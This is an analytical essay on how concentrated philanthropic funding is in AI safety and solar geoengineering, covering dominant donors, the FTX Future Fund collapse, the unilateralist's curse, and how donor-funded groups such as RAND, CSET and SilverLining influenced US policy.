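The comparison covers nearly two decades of solar geoengineering funding, plus commitments, but only one year of AI safety funding. The longer period makes solar geoengineering's donors look more diverse, because different donors led at different times. Gates led early on, and then Open Philanthropy awarded almost $5.3 million in the ten months from December 2016, when the whole field was receiving perhaps $8 million a year.

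Funding in a single recent year can also look very concentrated. In 2024, according to Sanborn and Sapinski's figures, Quadrature awarded about $28 million and Open Philanthropy about $2 million. Simons planned to spend $10 million a year. If these had been the only donors, Quadrature's share would have been 70%, about the same as Coefficient's in AI safety a year later. Its true share was lower, because several other foundations gave money without publishing the amounts. The shares also depend on when pledges are counted. The German Environment Agency puts Simons's entire multi-year budget, more than €45 million, in 2024, which would make Simons the largest donor that year instead of Quadrature.

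AI safety's largest donor may not have been much more dominant in 2025 than solar geoengineering's was in 2024. The fields may differ more in how long one donor remains the largest. Solar geoengineering's largest donor has changed several times. In AI safety, Coefficient gave almost seven times as much as the next funder in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give four times as much in 2026.

The gap between the fields may be narrowing. Quadrature and Simons account for just under two-thirds of the philanthropic money committed to solar geoengineering from 2026 onwards. Their shares alone would give that money an index of about 2,000. These figures may overstate the eventual concentration, because large foundations are more likely to announce plans years ahead and small donors may still contribute.

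AI safety, by contrast, seems to be becoming less concentrated, but that depends heavily on promised money. If the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing that counts as AI safety in 2026, Coefficient's share is 62% rather than 54%, and the index is about 4,200. If a quarter of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to risks other than AI, its share drops to 47% and the index to about 2,700. AI safety would still be more concentrated than solar geoengineering has been overall, but by much less than in 2025.

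### Whose money is it?

These figures treat each grantmaker as one funder, even if it has several donors or shares a donor with another grantmaker. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 and about $5 million of the first Lightcone Commons round. Adding that money to Coefficient's raises the 2026 share only from 54% to 56%. Double counting has an even smaller effect. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund made some grants through Manifund, but these totaled only $1.75 million in 2025.

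A correction in the opposite direction could be much larger, because Coefficient Giving says that over $200 million of the money it directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Good Ventures supplied 72% of the listed money if none of the other donors' money went to AI safety, and about 37% if all of it did. Even 37% is well above the share of any donor to solar geoengineering. But Coefficient's dominance as a grantmaker is more certain than Moskovitz and Tuna's as donors.

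Manifund's totals also leave out some grantmakers. The Future of Life Institute gave $7.1 million in 2025, too little to change the result. Astralis could matter slightly more, since it deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that had fallen in 2025, Coefficient's share would have been 69%.

The bigger omission is spending by AI companies and governments. Nvidia, for instance, has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. Counting company payrolls would reduce Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending, possibly by a lot. But that money would be less help to a nonprofit that needs a grant.

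Parts of solar geoengineering also depend on fewer funders than the overall figures suggest. Government money goes almost entirely to research, and Sanborn and Sapinski found that private funders made 95% of the payments to groups working on public awareness and advocacy. These groups can't expect much from the UK government, even though the UK is the field's second-largest funder. Researchers in developing countries have still fewer options, because more than 99% of the money comes from the Global North and nearly all of it stays there. The Degrees Initiative is the main funder of researchers in the Global South, with $8.2 million spent or committed across 27 countries. It may be nearly the only funder available to many of them, and it depends on a few foundations itself, including Quadrature and Coefficient Giving.

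## What does a dominant donor do to a small field?

Economists call a market with one dominant buyer a monopsony. The only large employer in a town can pay low wages because workers would have to move away to get a better offer. Grantees are in a similar position when one foundation supplies most of their field's money, although the foundation is usually trying to help them. In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors applied this idea to Coefficient Giving, arguing that two grantmakers of its present size would be better than one twice as large. The adviser also runs a fund and stands to gain if donors spread their money around, but the argument came with a useful test, which is whether anyone else could replace the main funder if it withdrew.

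A field can have many grantmakers and still depend heavily on one. Manifund lists 13 for AI safety, but if Coefficient had left, the other 12 would have had to more than triple their 2025 giving to replace its funding. In solar geoengineering, if Quadrature or Simons left, the remaining donors could fill the gap by giving about a third more.

### Dependence on one funder

A single programme officer at a dominant funder can decide whether an organisation survives, often with little information. The organisation may then plan around what it thinks the funder will like. The same adviser reports sitting in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Moskovitz accepted in 2024 that his funding decisions had had a chilling effect, though he was relying on a critic's account and said he hadn't intended it.

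This evidence is all anecdotal, and organisations of every kind consider what the people who pay them will think. A case where a grantee dropped work it believed in, or softened a finding, to keep its grant would be stronger evidence, but neither account includes one.

A donor can also change a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing people who already agree with it. When Open Philanthropy explained its 2017 grant to Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, it described the programme's co-leader, David Keith, as "relatively aligned with us". It meant that he was pragmatic, aware of trade-offs and concerned with global rather than national interests. Those are good qualities in a scientist, but if one foundation has most of the money and always looks for them, after some years the field will be full of people who sincerely share its outlook.

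Harvard's programme had some protection against this. Its grants were open to sceptics, and its founding overview, SGRP (2017), placed the historian of science Naomi Oreskes on the advisory committee and described a forum for committed supporters as "non-governing". The programme also had many donors. The Salata Institute's *The Harvard Solar Geoengineering Research Program* names 30 and says the programme refused anonymous gifts. To keep out fossil-fuel interests, staff scored donors from 1 to 5 on both their ties to the industry and their lack of commitment to climate action, multiplied the two scores, and rejected anyone above 10. Exxon would have scored 25, and the Rockefeller Foundation, whose wealth originally came from oil, would have scored 6.

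These rules did nothing about donors who favoured the technology itself. One of the 30, the technology investor Chris Sacca, has said that humanity has no chance of survival unless it reflects sunlight. Talati and colleagues cite this as a clear example of a major funder who wants the research to come out a certain way. They don't show that Sacca influenced any study, and a programme with 30 donors might easily have managed without his money. However, Harvard's list gives no amounts, so a few large gifts could have made up most of the total.

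Outsiders know even less about who funded the University of Washington's experiment in Alameda. The head of SilverLining, a nonprofit that helped guide the project, said it had provided about 10% of the funding and that the money was philanthropic, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won’t Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. The other 90% has no public breakdown, so outsiders can't judge whether the project depended on one donor.

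### What happens when the money stops

The FTX Future Fund is the best-known case of a donor failing. It supported AI safety and other causes concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, and most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It launched in February 2022, planning to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters article.

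FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and said they were "devastated" that it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each. Some academic grantees never got their money, and others tried to return it before a court could order them to. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

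The Future Fund was the second large donor in its field, though its collapse is often told as a warning about relying on one donor. Open Philanthropy, the first, did not immediately replace the lost money. Karnofsky announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new commitments aimed at the long-term future, including those on AI risk, while it worked out how much more selective it would have to be. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a forum post from around the same time, put the FTX Foundation's giving at $160 million by September 2022 and doubted that Open Philanthropy had enough staff to evaluate the extra applications.

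Money was a problem as well as staff time. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the source of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen heavily in the same year. A second donor helps protect a field against the first losing interest, but provides less protection if both fortunes can shrink in the same year.

The other AI safety case is smaller, and the donor was not in trouble. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one area. Good Ventures said that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many subjects, that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the cuts were no reflection on the value of the grantees' work. Grantees could therefore lose their funding through no fault of their own, because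 one couple and their advisers could not give enough attention to every subject they funded.

Most of the subjects known to have lost support were in animal welfare, but the cuts are still a rare chance to see whether other funders replace a dominant one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described its losses in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...*. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insect welfare through 2026, but the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for research on whether digital systems could be sentient, but had no long-term commitments. This is one organisation's account, and it was asking for donations at the time. If its experience was typical, other funders replaced only part of the money, and only for a while,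 even though the cuts were tiny by the main donor's standards.

Good Ventures said it hoped other donors would take over some of this work and make the fields less dependent on it. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes a major shift towards working with other funders and reports surprising early success. This makes the money more secure but does less to diversify judgement, because the new donors are taking advice from the same Open Philanthropy staff.

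In solar geoengineering, SRM360's figures show government funding disappearing from one year to the next in the years after 2012. Philanthropic funding, which SRM360 warns can disappear in the same way, stayed below $5 million a year until 2016, ran at $5–10 million from 2017 to 2023, and passed $20 million in 2024. At least over this short period, funding from several donors was steadier than funding from governments, even though individual donors started and stopped giving.

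### Who chooses the questions

SRM360 also says that funding strongly influences which questions researchers ask about solar geoengineering, how they study them, and in which countries. This is plausible, but SRM360 does not measure it. The evidence is strongest on where research happens. The Degrees Initiative supplied more than half of the money for work in the Global South through 2024, and much of that research would probably not exist if its donors had funded more work at American universities instead.

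The evidence on whether donors influence research topics is harder to interpret. *Geoengineering Is Moving Out of the Margins. Who's Funding This Controversial Field?* cites Harvard's count, which found that foundations in North America gave about $18 million and governments about $7 million between 2008 and 2019. Most of the private money went to research on policy and regulation, and less to advancing the technology. The largest foundations in the field today, Simons and Quadrature, have favoured physical science. Private funding therefore seems to have changed emphasis when the leading donors changed, as it would if donors were setting the agenda.

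Another possible explanation is that researchers needed different things in 2010 and 2024. Necheles and colleagues found that funding for pure natural science rose and then fell between 2008 and 2018, and government funding followed a similar path, so donors may have been paying for what governments neglected. They also warn that their data are too few and incomplete for a thorough analysis of trends. Nobody has yet shown that a donor stopped an important question from being studied, but the size of recent gifts makes it easier for a donor to do so by accident. In 2024 Quadrature planned to spend $40 million over three years, double what all foundations and wealthy donors gave from 2008 to 2018.

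A clearer example comes from AI safety, where Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore whether digital minds could matter morally. Good Ventures declined to fund this work in 2024 but was willing again by October 2025. For more than a year, the staff could not use their main source of money for a subject they thought worth funding, because the donors were unconvinced or worried that it would harm their other work. Some other donors still funded it. A dominant donor's refusal to fund a subject can therefore slow work on it a lot without stopping it.

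A donor's size can also lead it to overlook some projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported early and speculative projects, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026. They totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. EA Funds, which ran the fund, says that many institutional funders don't make such small grants, and that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. It also says that funders of new projects often start from their own view of what should exist and then look for someone to build it, so they miss ideas that nobody thought to ask for. EA Funds was raising money for a successor when it wrote this, but it is plausible that a foundation with hundreds of millions to give away would not consider a $25,000 application worth the time to review.

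### What concentration is good for

A dominant donor can act fast. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. No group of small donors could have agreed on such an increase in time. This speed mainly helps with large sums, since EA Funds says big funders can rarely reply to small applicants within weeks.

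Expertise also improves with size. Grantmakers who have read thousands of applications know who else is working on a problem and what usually goes wrong. Donors acting alone tend to fund whatever is easiest to find, which is often what least needs more money, and each has to repeat the same checks. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford and a well-known critic of large-scale philanthropy, makes a similar point in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He says that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of these. He suggests giving through an organisation like Coefficient as a way to do all three.

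Dominant donors may also be more willing to pay for neglected work. When a field has several funders of similar size, each can wait for another to pay for the workshops and training that benefit them all. Open Philanthropy hesitated in this way about funding AI work after Musk's gift in 2015. A donor who knows that nobody else will pay has no reason to wait, and Open Philanthropy was roughly in that position when it first funded SRMGI.

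### The unilateralist's curse

The most interesting argument for having few funders comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In its example about solar geoengineering, twenty well-meaning countries can each cool the planet with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of twenty estimates is likely to be too high.

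In their model, each party estimates the value of a project with some random error. If the project is harmful, each has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it good. The probability that at least one of *N* parties makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. When the project's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single party goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

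Independent funders face the same problem. Suppose each backs a harmful project with probability 0.1 and rejects a good one with probability 0.4. These numbers are invented, but it seems reasonable to assume that cautious funders reject good projects more often than they back harmful ones. With five funders, the chance that at least one backs the harmful project is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that at least one backs the good project is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%.

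| Arrangement | Harmful project gets funded | Good project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 60% |
| Two funders, either can act | 19% | 84% |
| Three funders, any can act | 27% | 94% |
| Five funders, any can act | 41% | 99% |
| Five funders, at least two must agree | 8% | 91% |
| Five funders, a majority must agree | 1% | 68% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second funder, who adds 24 percentage points to the good project's chances and 9 to the harmful one's. The fifth funder adds less than 2 points to the good project's chances and almost 7 to the harmful one's. If good and harmful proposals are equally common and equally important, three funders are best. If the harmful ones do twice as much damage as the good ones do good, two are best, and if they do more than about 2.7 times as much, one is best.

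Five funders who require two to agree do better than a single funder, both at avoiding harmful grants and at making good ones. This holds even though people in both fields worry about harms much larger than the benefits of a typical grant, which seems to favour a single funder. Bostrom and colleagues propose similar remedies, in which the parties share what they know, lower their own estimates to allow for being the most optimistic, or vote. In their simulations, a majority vote did almost as well as perfect knowledge. Even a custom of asking one other grantmaker before backing something risky would help, provided funders dropped the grant if that grantmaker objected.

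The curse also depends on how much a project costs. A risky $50,000 study could get its money from any of the 13 AI safety funders on Manifund's list or from many private individuals, while a $100 million project might have only one realistic source. A dominant donor is therefore much better at preventing expensive mistakes than cheap ones, but good projects that need a lot of money also get only one chance at funding. Donors also can't veto projects that investors will pay for, so Make Sunsets launches its balloons whether or not Simons or Quadrature approve.

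Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the majority has a drawback too, since many people now admired for their achievements acted against the judgement of their peers. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent action for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, uses the historical record as evidence against the whole idea of the curse. The histories of these two fields give that objection some support. If the large foundations had voted on AI safety in 2010, they would almost certainly have turned it down, and solar geoengineering probably wouldn't have done much better.

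### When funders think alike

All these percentages are calculated as if funders made their mistakes independently, but in small fields they often don't. The new head of EA Funds' AI fund used to run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and the fund's adviser used to head the fund it replaces. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new foundation is likely to hire them from an old one. Funders can also share a donor: Moskovitz's money supports three of the grantmakers on Manifund's list.

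If five funders always reached the same conclusion, they would act as a single funder, and the chance of funding would return to 10% for a harmful project and 60% for a good one. If they decided together half the time and independently the other half, a harmful project would get funded about 25% of the time and a good one about 79% of the time. Funders who think alike, perhaps because they trained in the same office, are less prone to the unilateralist's curse, but they are also less likely to fund a good project that one of them has missed.

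This makes the number of grantmakers less important than it first appears. Splitting Coefficient Giving in half would protect grantees if one half failed or lost interest, but it would do little about shared blind spots unless the two halves hired different kinds of people. Similarly, solar geoengineering may gain more from the different motives of its government agencies, foundations and investors than from the number of funders. Those motives bring other problems, but the funders are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

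### Should private donors have this power?

Even a donor who made no mistakes would make decisions that affect people who never chose that donor. Reich and Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argued about this on 9 July 2026 at an event held by the magazine Asterisk. Coefficient funds Asterisk, and Reich was on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became independent, so the speakers and their host already had ties.

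Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". That makes it a form of power, which he thinks deserves scrutiny rather than gratitude in a democracy. He sees a proper role for donors in paying for long, risky experiments that governments and markets avoid, then asking the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work. He thinks donors should behave like petitioners, but says most of the company founders he knows are not inclined to.

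Berger sees a large gift as much like a small one, in that donors are spending their own money on what they think would make the world better. He thinks requiring a public justification leaves too little room for individual freedom. He also argues that democracies neglect those who can't vote in them. A malaria vaccine, for example, mostly benefits people with no representative in Washington and too little money to interest drug companies. He says democracies also neglect farm animals and people who would move to a city if it built more housing.

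Reich replied that having a moral vision doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies and limited accountability while they carry it out. He described Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try the curriculum in American schools. Reich said he also has ideas about education while exercising, but other people don't have to live with the results.

Berger's argument from freedom is weakest where one donor dominates. A person who gives $100 to AI safety is expressing an opinion, but Moskovitz and Tuna's giving does much to determine which AI safety organisations exist, and it is hard to see that as only a larger expression of opinion. Reich admits that his own account doesn't transfer easily to global problems, because there is no world government to petition. If donors funded a planet-cooling experiment and it worked, no legislature could approve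 using the technique on behalf of everyone affected.

Berger's point about people without a vote applies to solar geoengineering, and it is a good reason to fund scientists in countries that might suffer from it. But people in those countries can't vote out an American foundation either, and nobody could opt out of a dimmer sky the way they could refuse a malaria vaccine.

Reich also warned that donors are most likely to become a plutocratic force when they try to change public policy, and donors in both fields have paid people to do that. He says the public should judge the results, which requires experts who don't depend on the donor. If one foundation has paid to train and employ many of the specialists, a government may struggle to find independent advice.

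## How did donor money reach government policy?

Foundations cannot regulate AI companies or decide whether the world should use solar geoengineering, so donors who cared about these questions needed governments to act. Donors in both fields used much the same methods. They paid for research and reports, trained people or placed them near officials, and supported groups that asked for particular measures. Some public programmes and rules followed.

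It is harder to tell how much of this the donors caused. In a few cases, someone involved has described what they did, or a proposal closely resembles a later rule. More often, the only evidence is that a grant came shortly before a policy.

### Research and reports

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. That was more than seven times the total it had given to work on AI risk by October 2016. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had worked at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. He moved to the White House in 2021 and then became head of RAND, a much older think tank that runs four research centres for the federal government. Open Philanthropy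 also supported him at RAND.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Training programme and research fund |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Training, research fund, graduate school, China centre |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Training programme and research fund |
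| August 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Same purposes as in October 2023 |

This list omits a smaller CSET grant from January 2021, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* mentions, and a RAND grant from July 2024. CSET describes a $42 million grant that brought its total funding to over $100 million. The $42 million probably combines the two grants from 2021. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied $97 million of the total. The Hewlett Foundation, which also helped found Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, gave $2 million in 2019 to CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

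Matheny could spend the RAND gifts at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* praises his earlier work, including his time in the White House, in explaining the first gift. He already had access to government, so Open Philanthropy's money can't have been what gave it to him. The money gave him staff and a research budget to use that access.

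Solar geoengineering's donors spent far less on reaching the federal government. SilverLining, the nonprofit that later helped guide the Alameda experiment, announced a $3 million research fund in October 2020. CSET's first grant alone was eighteen times the size. Five programmes shared SilverLining's money, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NCAR, NOAA lead efforts to understand risks and benefits of solar geoenginering* (2020). One was at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, so a private donor was paying for solar geoengineering research in a laboratory usually funded by the government's National Science Foundation.

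In March 2021 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, recommended that the country spend $100 million to $200 million over five years on solar geoengineering research, under strict rules. Federal agencies and private foundations shared the cost of the report, the most authoritative in the field. Donors therefore helped to pay for the advice, but the Academies chose the committee, and government bodies wanted the study too. Congress also had an overview from its own researchers that did not depend on any donor, the Congressional Research Service's *Solar Geoengineering and Climate Change* (2023).

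### People in government

In January 2022, Open Philanthropy granted $2,869,940 for that year's class of its Technology Policy Fellowship, which became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed money, which appears to be the same grant, and that Good Ventures gave another $11.8 million in 2023.

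Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology. It then helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of these three senators had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth fellow had come to Congress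 straight from OpenAI and worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped to propose licences for AI developers.

The fellows were clearly well placed, but their effect on policy is much less clear. Horizon's own profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. Both received offers to stay on in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, and it went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Washington Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape his bill and got no answer. Banks may have wanted a tougher policy on China anyway, as many Republicans do.

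Horizon told the Washington Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices direct the fellows' work. It says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to the institute said that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The placements fit this description fairly well, with nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon's answer doesn't entirely meet that objection, because a fellow can follow a senator's every instruction and still decide which experts the senator hears from.

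The effect may also outlast the fellowship. Critics worry about fellows staying in government, and Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was recommending Horizon to them, so it had reason to stress this success.

The best-documented placement happened before Horizon existed. While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, also under the 1970 law. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork through a freedom of information request and reported on it in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan became one of the main designers of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The record of who hired him and what he worked on is much stronger evidence of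 influence than a fellow's presence in an office.

The same paperwork shows that Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Donors pay Horizon fellows, but they did not pay Buchanan while he worked for the president. He told the newspaper that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts. Open Philanthropy had helped to build the institution that made him an obvious candidate, but nothing in the paperwork suggests that the funder told him what to recommend.

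Solar geoengineering never had a comparable fellowship, and some of its advocates now consider that a mistake. Segall and Margetts, who manage a small advocacy nonprofit, Climate Hub, argued in 2026 that governments have almost no capacity to deal with solar geoengineering, and asked donors in the effective altruism movement to help build that capacity. By their estimate, the world spends less than $15 million a year on governance and advocacy for solar geoengineering and related ideas such as stabilising glaciers. Open Philanthropy gave RAND slightly more than $15 million in 2023.

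### Asking for particular measures

SilverLining had an early success in Congress, though its role is less well documented than its later reputation might suggest. In December 2019, Congress passed a $1.4 trillion spending package that set aside at least $4 million for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to study the stratosphere, including proposals to cool the climate by injecting material into it. The same week, Representative Jerry McNerney introduced a bill to set up a formal NOAA programme, according to MIT Technology Review's *The US government will begin to fund geoengineering research* (2019).

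Grist's *The climate policy milestone that was buried in the 2020 budget* reports that SilverLining collaborated with McNerney on the bill. The bill did not become law, and the $4 million came through the spending package instead. SilverLining may well have encouraged both, since the same few people were interested in the subject, but the documented collaboration was on the bill. Kelly Wanser, who runs SilverLining, told Grist that a country might study the technology to find out whether it would help against rapid warming, or to persuade another country that it would not.

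The quiet way the money arrived bothered even people who supported research. In *A Small Provision in the FY20 Spending Package*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Talati (2020) argued that a federal programme that allowed outdoor experiments was at best premature, because the National Academies had not yet reported and the public had not had a say. She wanted NOAA to spend the $4 million on observing the stratosphere and its natural changes. According to Legal Planet's *The U.S. Government Is Researching Solar Geoengineering. Now What?* (2021), Congress renewed and expanded the programme in December 2020. That was three months before the Academies published their report, which therefore cannot have prompted the programme, though it may have helped to keep it going.

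AI safety groups had more ways to reach lawmakers. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists witnesses from both RAND and CSET at a hearing on threats from advanced technology on 19 September 2023. The two institutions were separate, but the same foundation funded both. The RAND witness, Jeff Alstott, had worked in the White House, as Matheny had. Several of his six proposals reappeared in some form in a presidential order six weeks later.

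In the states, donor-backed groups openly sought laws. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and help promote it, and their role is on the public record. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a narrower one, sponsored by other advocacy groups, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The first campaign probably made the second bill easier to pass, although legislators and Newsom's own expert panel also contributed a lot.

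### What governments adopted

The NOAA programme was modest but lasted several years. According to NOAA, Congress has written specific language about it into the agency's annual budget since 2020. NOAA scientists used computer models, laboratory work and atmospheric observations to study what changes the reflectivity of the stratosphere and of low clouds over the sea. This research was fairly close to what Talati had recommended.

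In 2022 Congress also told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to prepare a framework for publicly funded research. The office published the resulting *Congressionally Mandated Report on Solar Radiation Modification* on 30 June 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) read it as a proposal for a comprehensive five-year federal programme, but the report stressed that it did not signify any change in policy. According to NBC Boston, a senior official said there were no plans for a comprehensive research programme, even though the report found a "compelling case for research". Inside Climate News' *New Federal Report on Research Into Sun-Dimming Technologies* contrasted the report with calls from hundreds of scientists for an international agreement not to use the technology.

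SilverLining (2023) welcomed the report as a landmark and noted that NOAA had led it. This suggests indirect influence, because the small programme that began in 2020 gave NOAA people who could later write about the subject with authority. SilverLining had also called for $13 billion more for US climate science over five years, but advocates won far less: official attention and a few million dollars a year.

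Governments outside the United States adopted even less. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and passed neither (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026).

AI safety's biggest early success was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. RAND's part in it is better documented than almost anything else in either field. That month, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico reported that RAND personnel had supplied substantial written drafts, especially for the section on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 another spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order, though RAND researchers had given technical input. By all these accounts RAND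 helped with the order, but they differ on how much it wrote.

Senator Ted Cruz went further, claiming in a letter to RAND that the order captured all six recommendations from RAND's testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Both documents are public, so anyone can compare the testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), with *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023).

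| Alstott's proposal | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report them; cloud companies report and check foreign customers only |
| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold report how they protect their models |
| Independent assessors review the largest models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests; no power to stop a release |
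| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent in the safety section |
| Gene-synthesis companies check their customers | Government writes a screening framework, which suppliers to federally funded researchers must follow |
| Companies screen synthetic DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | Covered by the same framework, with the details left to agencies |

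Cruz overstated the match. The order covered five of the six subjects, but it usually called for reports or guidelines where Alstott had wanted binding duties. It left out the power to hold back an unsafe model, the proposal companies had most reason to fear. The overlap is still too large to be a coincidence, and the shared threshold of 10²⁶ operations is quite specific. But the testimony may not have been the source. RAND staff were helping with the order at about the same time, so Alstott could have been describing ideas that officials already liked.

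At least one provision of the order had another origin. Sella Nevo directs a RAND centre that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he said that the rules on protecting models from theft were already in voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from companies months before his report on the subject. He said that his centre had not been directly involved in the order but might have indirectly influenced other parts of it. He also complained of Politico's conspiratorial tone, saying that advising policymakers is "literally what we do".

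Cruz and others cited the $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023, but $10.5 million of it came in October, the month Biden signed the order, and can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that the October gift was also partly for a graduate school and a centre on China. The April gift of $5.5 million could have paid for relevant work. There is therefore strong evidence that RAND influenced the order, moderate evidence that Open Philanthropy's money made RAND better able to do so, and weak evidence that the foundation decided what RAND proposed.

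### How the gains were lost

The solar geoengineering reversal began in Alameda, which suspended the sea-salt experiment in spring 2024 after learning about it largely from the press. A review for the city found no measurable health risk from the spray, but the council voted in June to refuse permission. In its headline about the decision, Scientific American said that the refusal wouldn't stop rich donors from trying again.

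State legislatures then went much further than a city council could. In 2024, Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, weather or intensity of sunlight. Florida followed in 2025 and made it a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Many supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already spraying the public with chemicals, a conspiracy theory decades older than SilverLining. Concern about donors was a smaller part of this backlash, although Bill Gates often appears in the theories.

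US funding for the research has since nearly ended. The bans probably made the subject harder to defend, but the second Trump administration has also tried to cut almost every kind of climate research. NOAA's programme would have been vulnerable to these cuts even if Alameda's council had welcomed the experiment.

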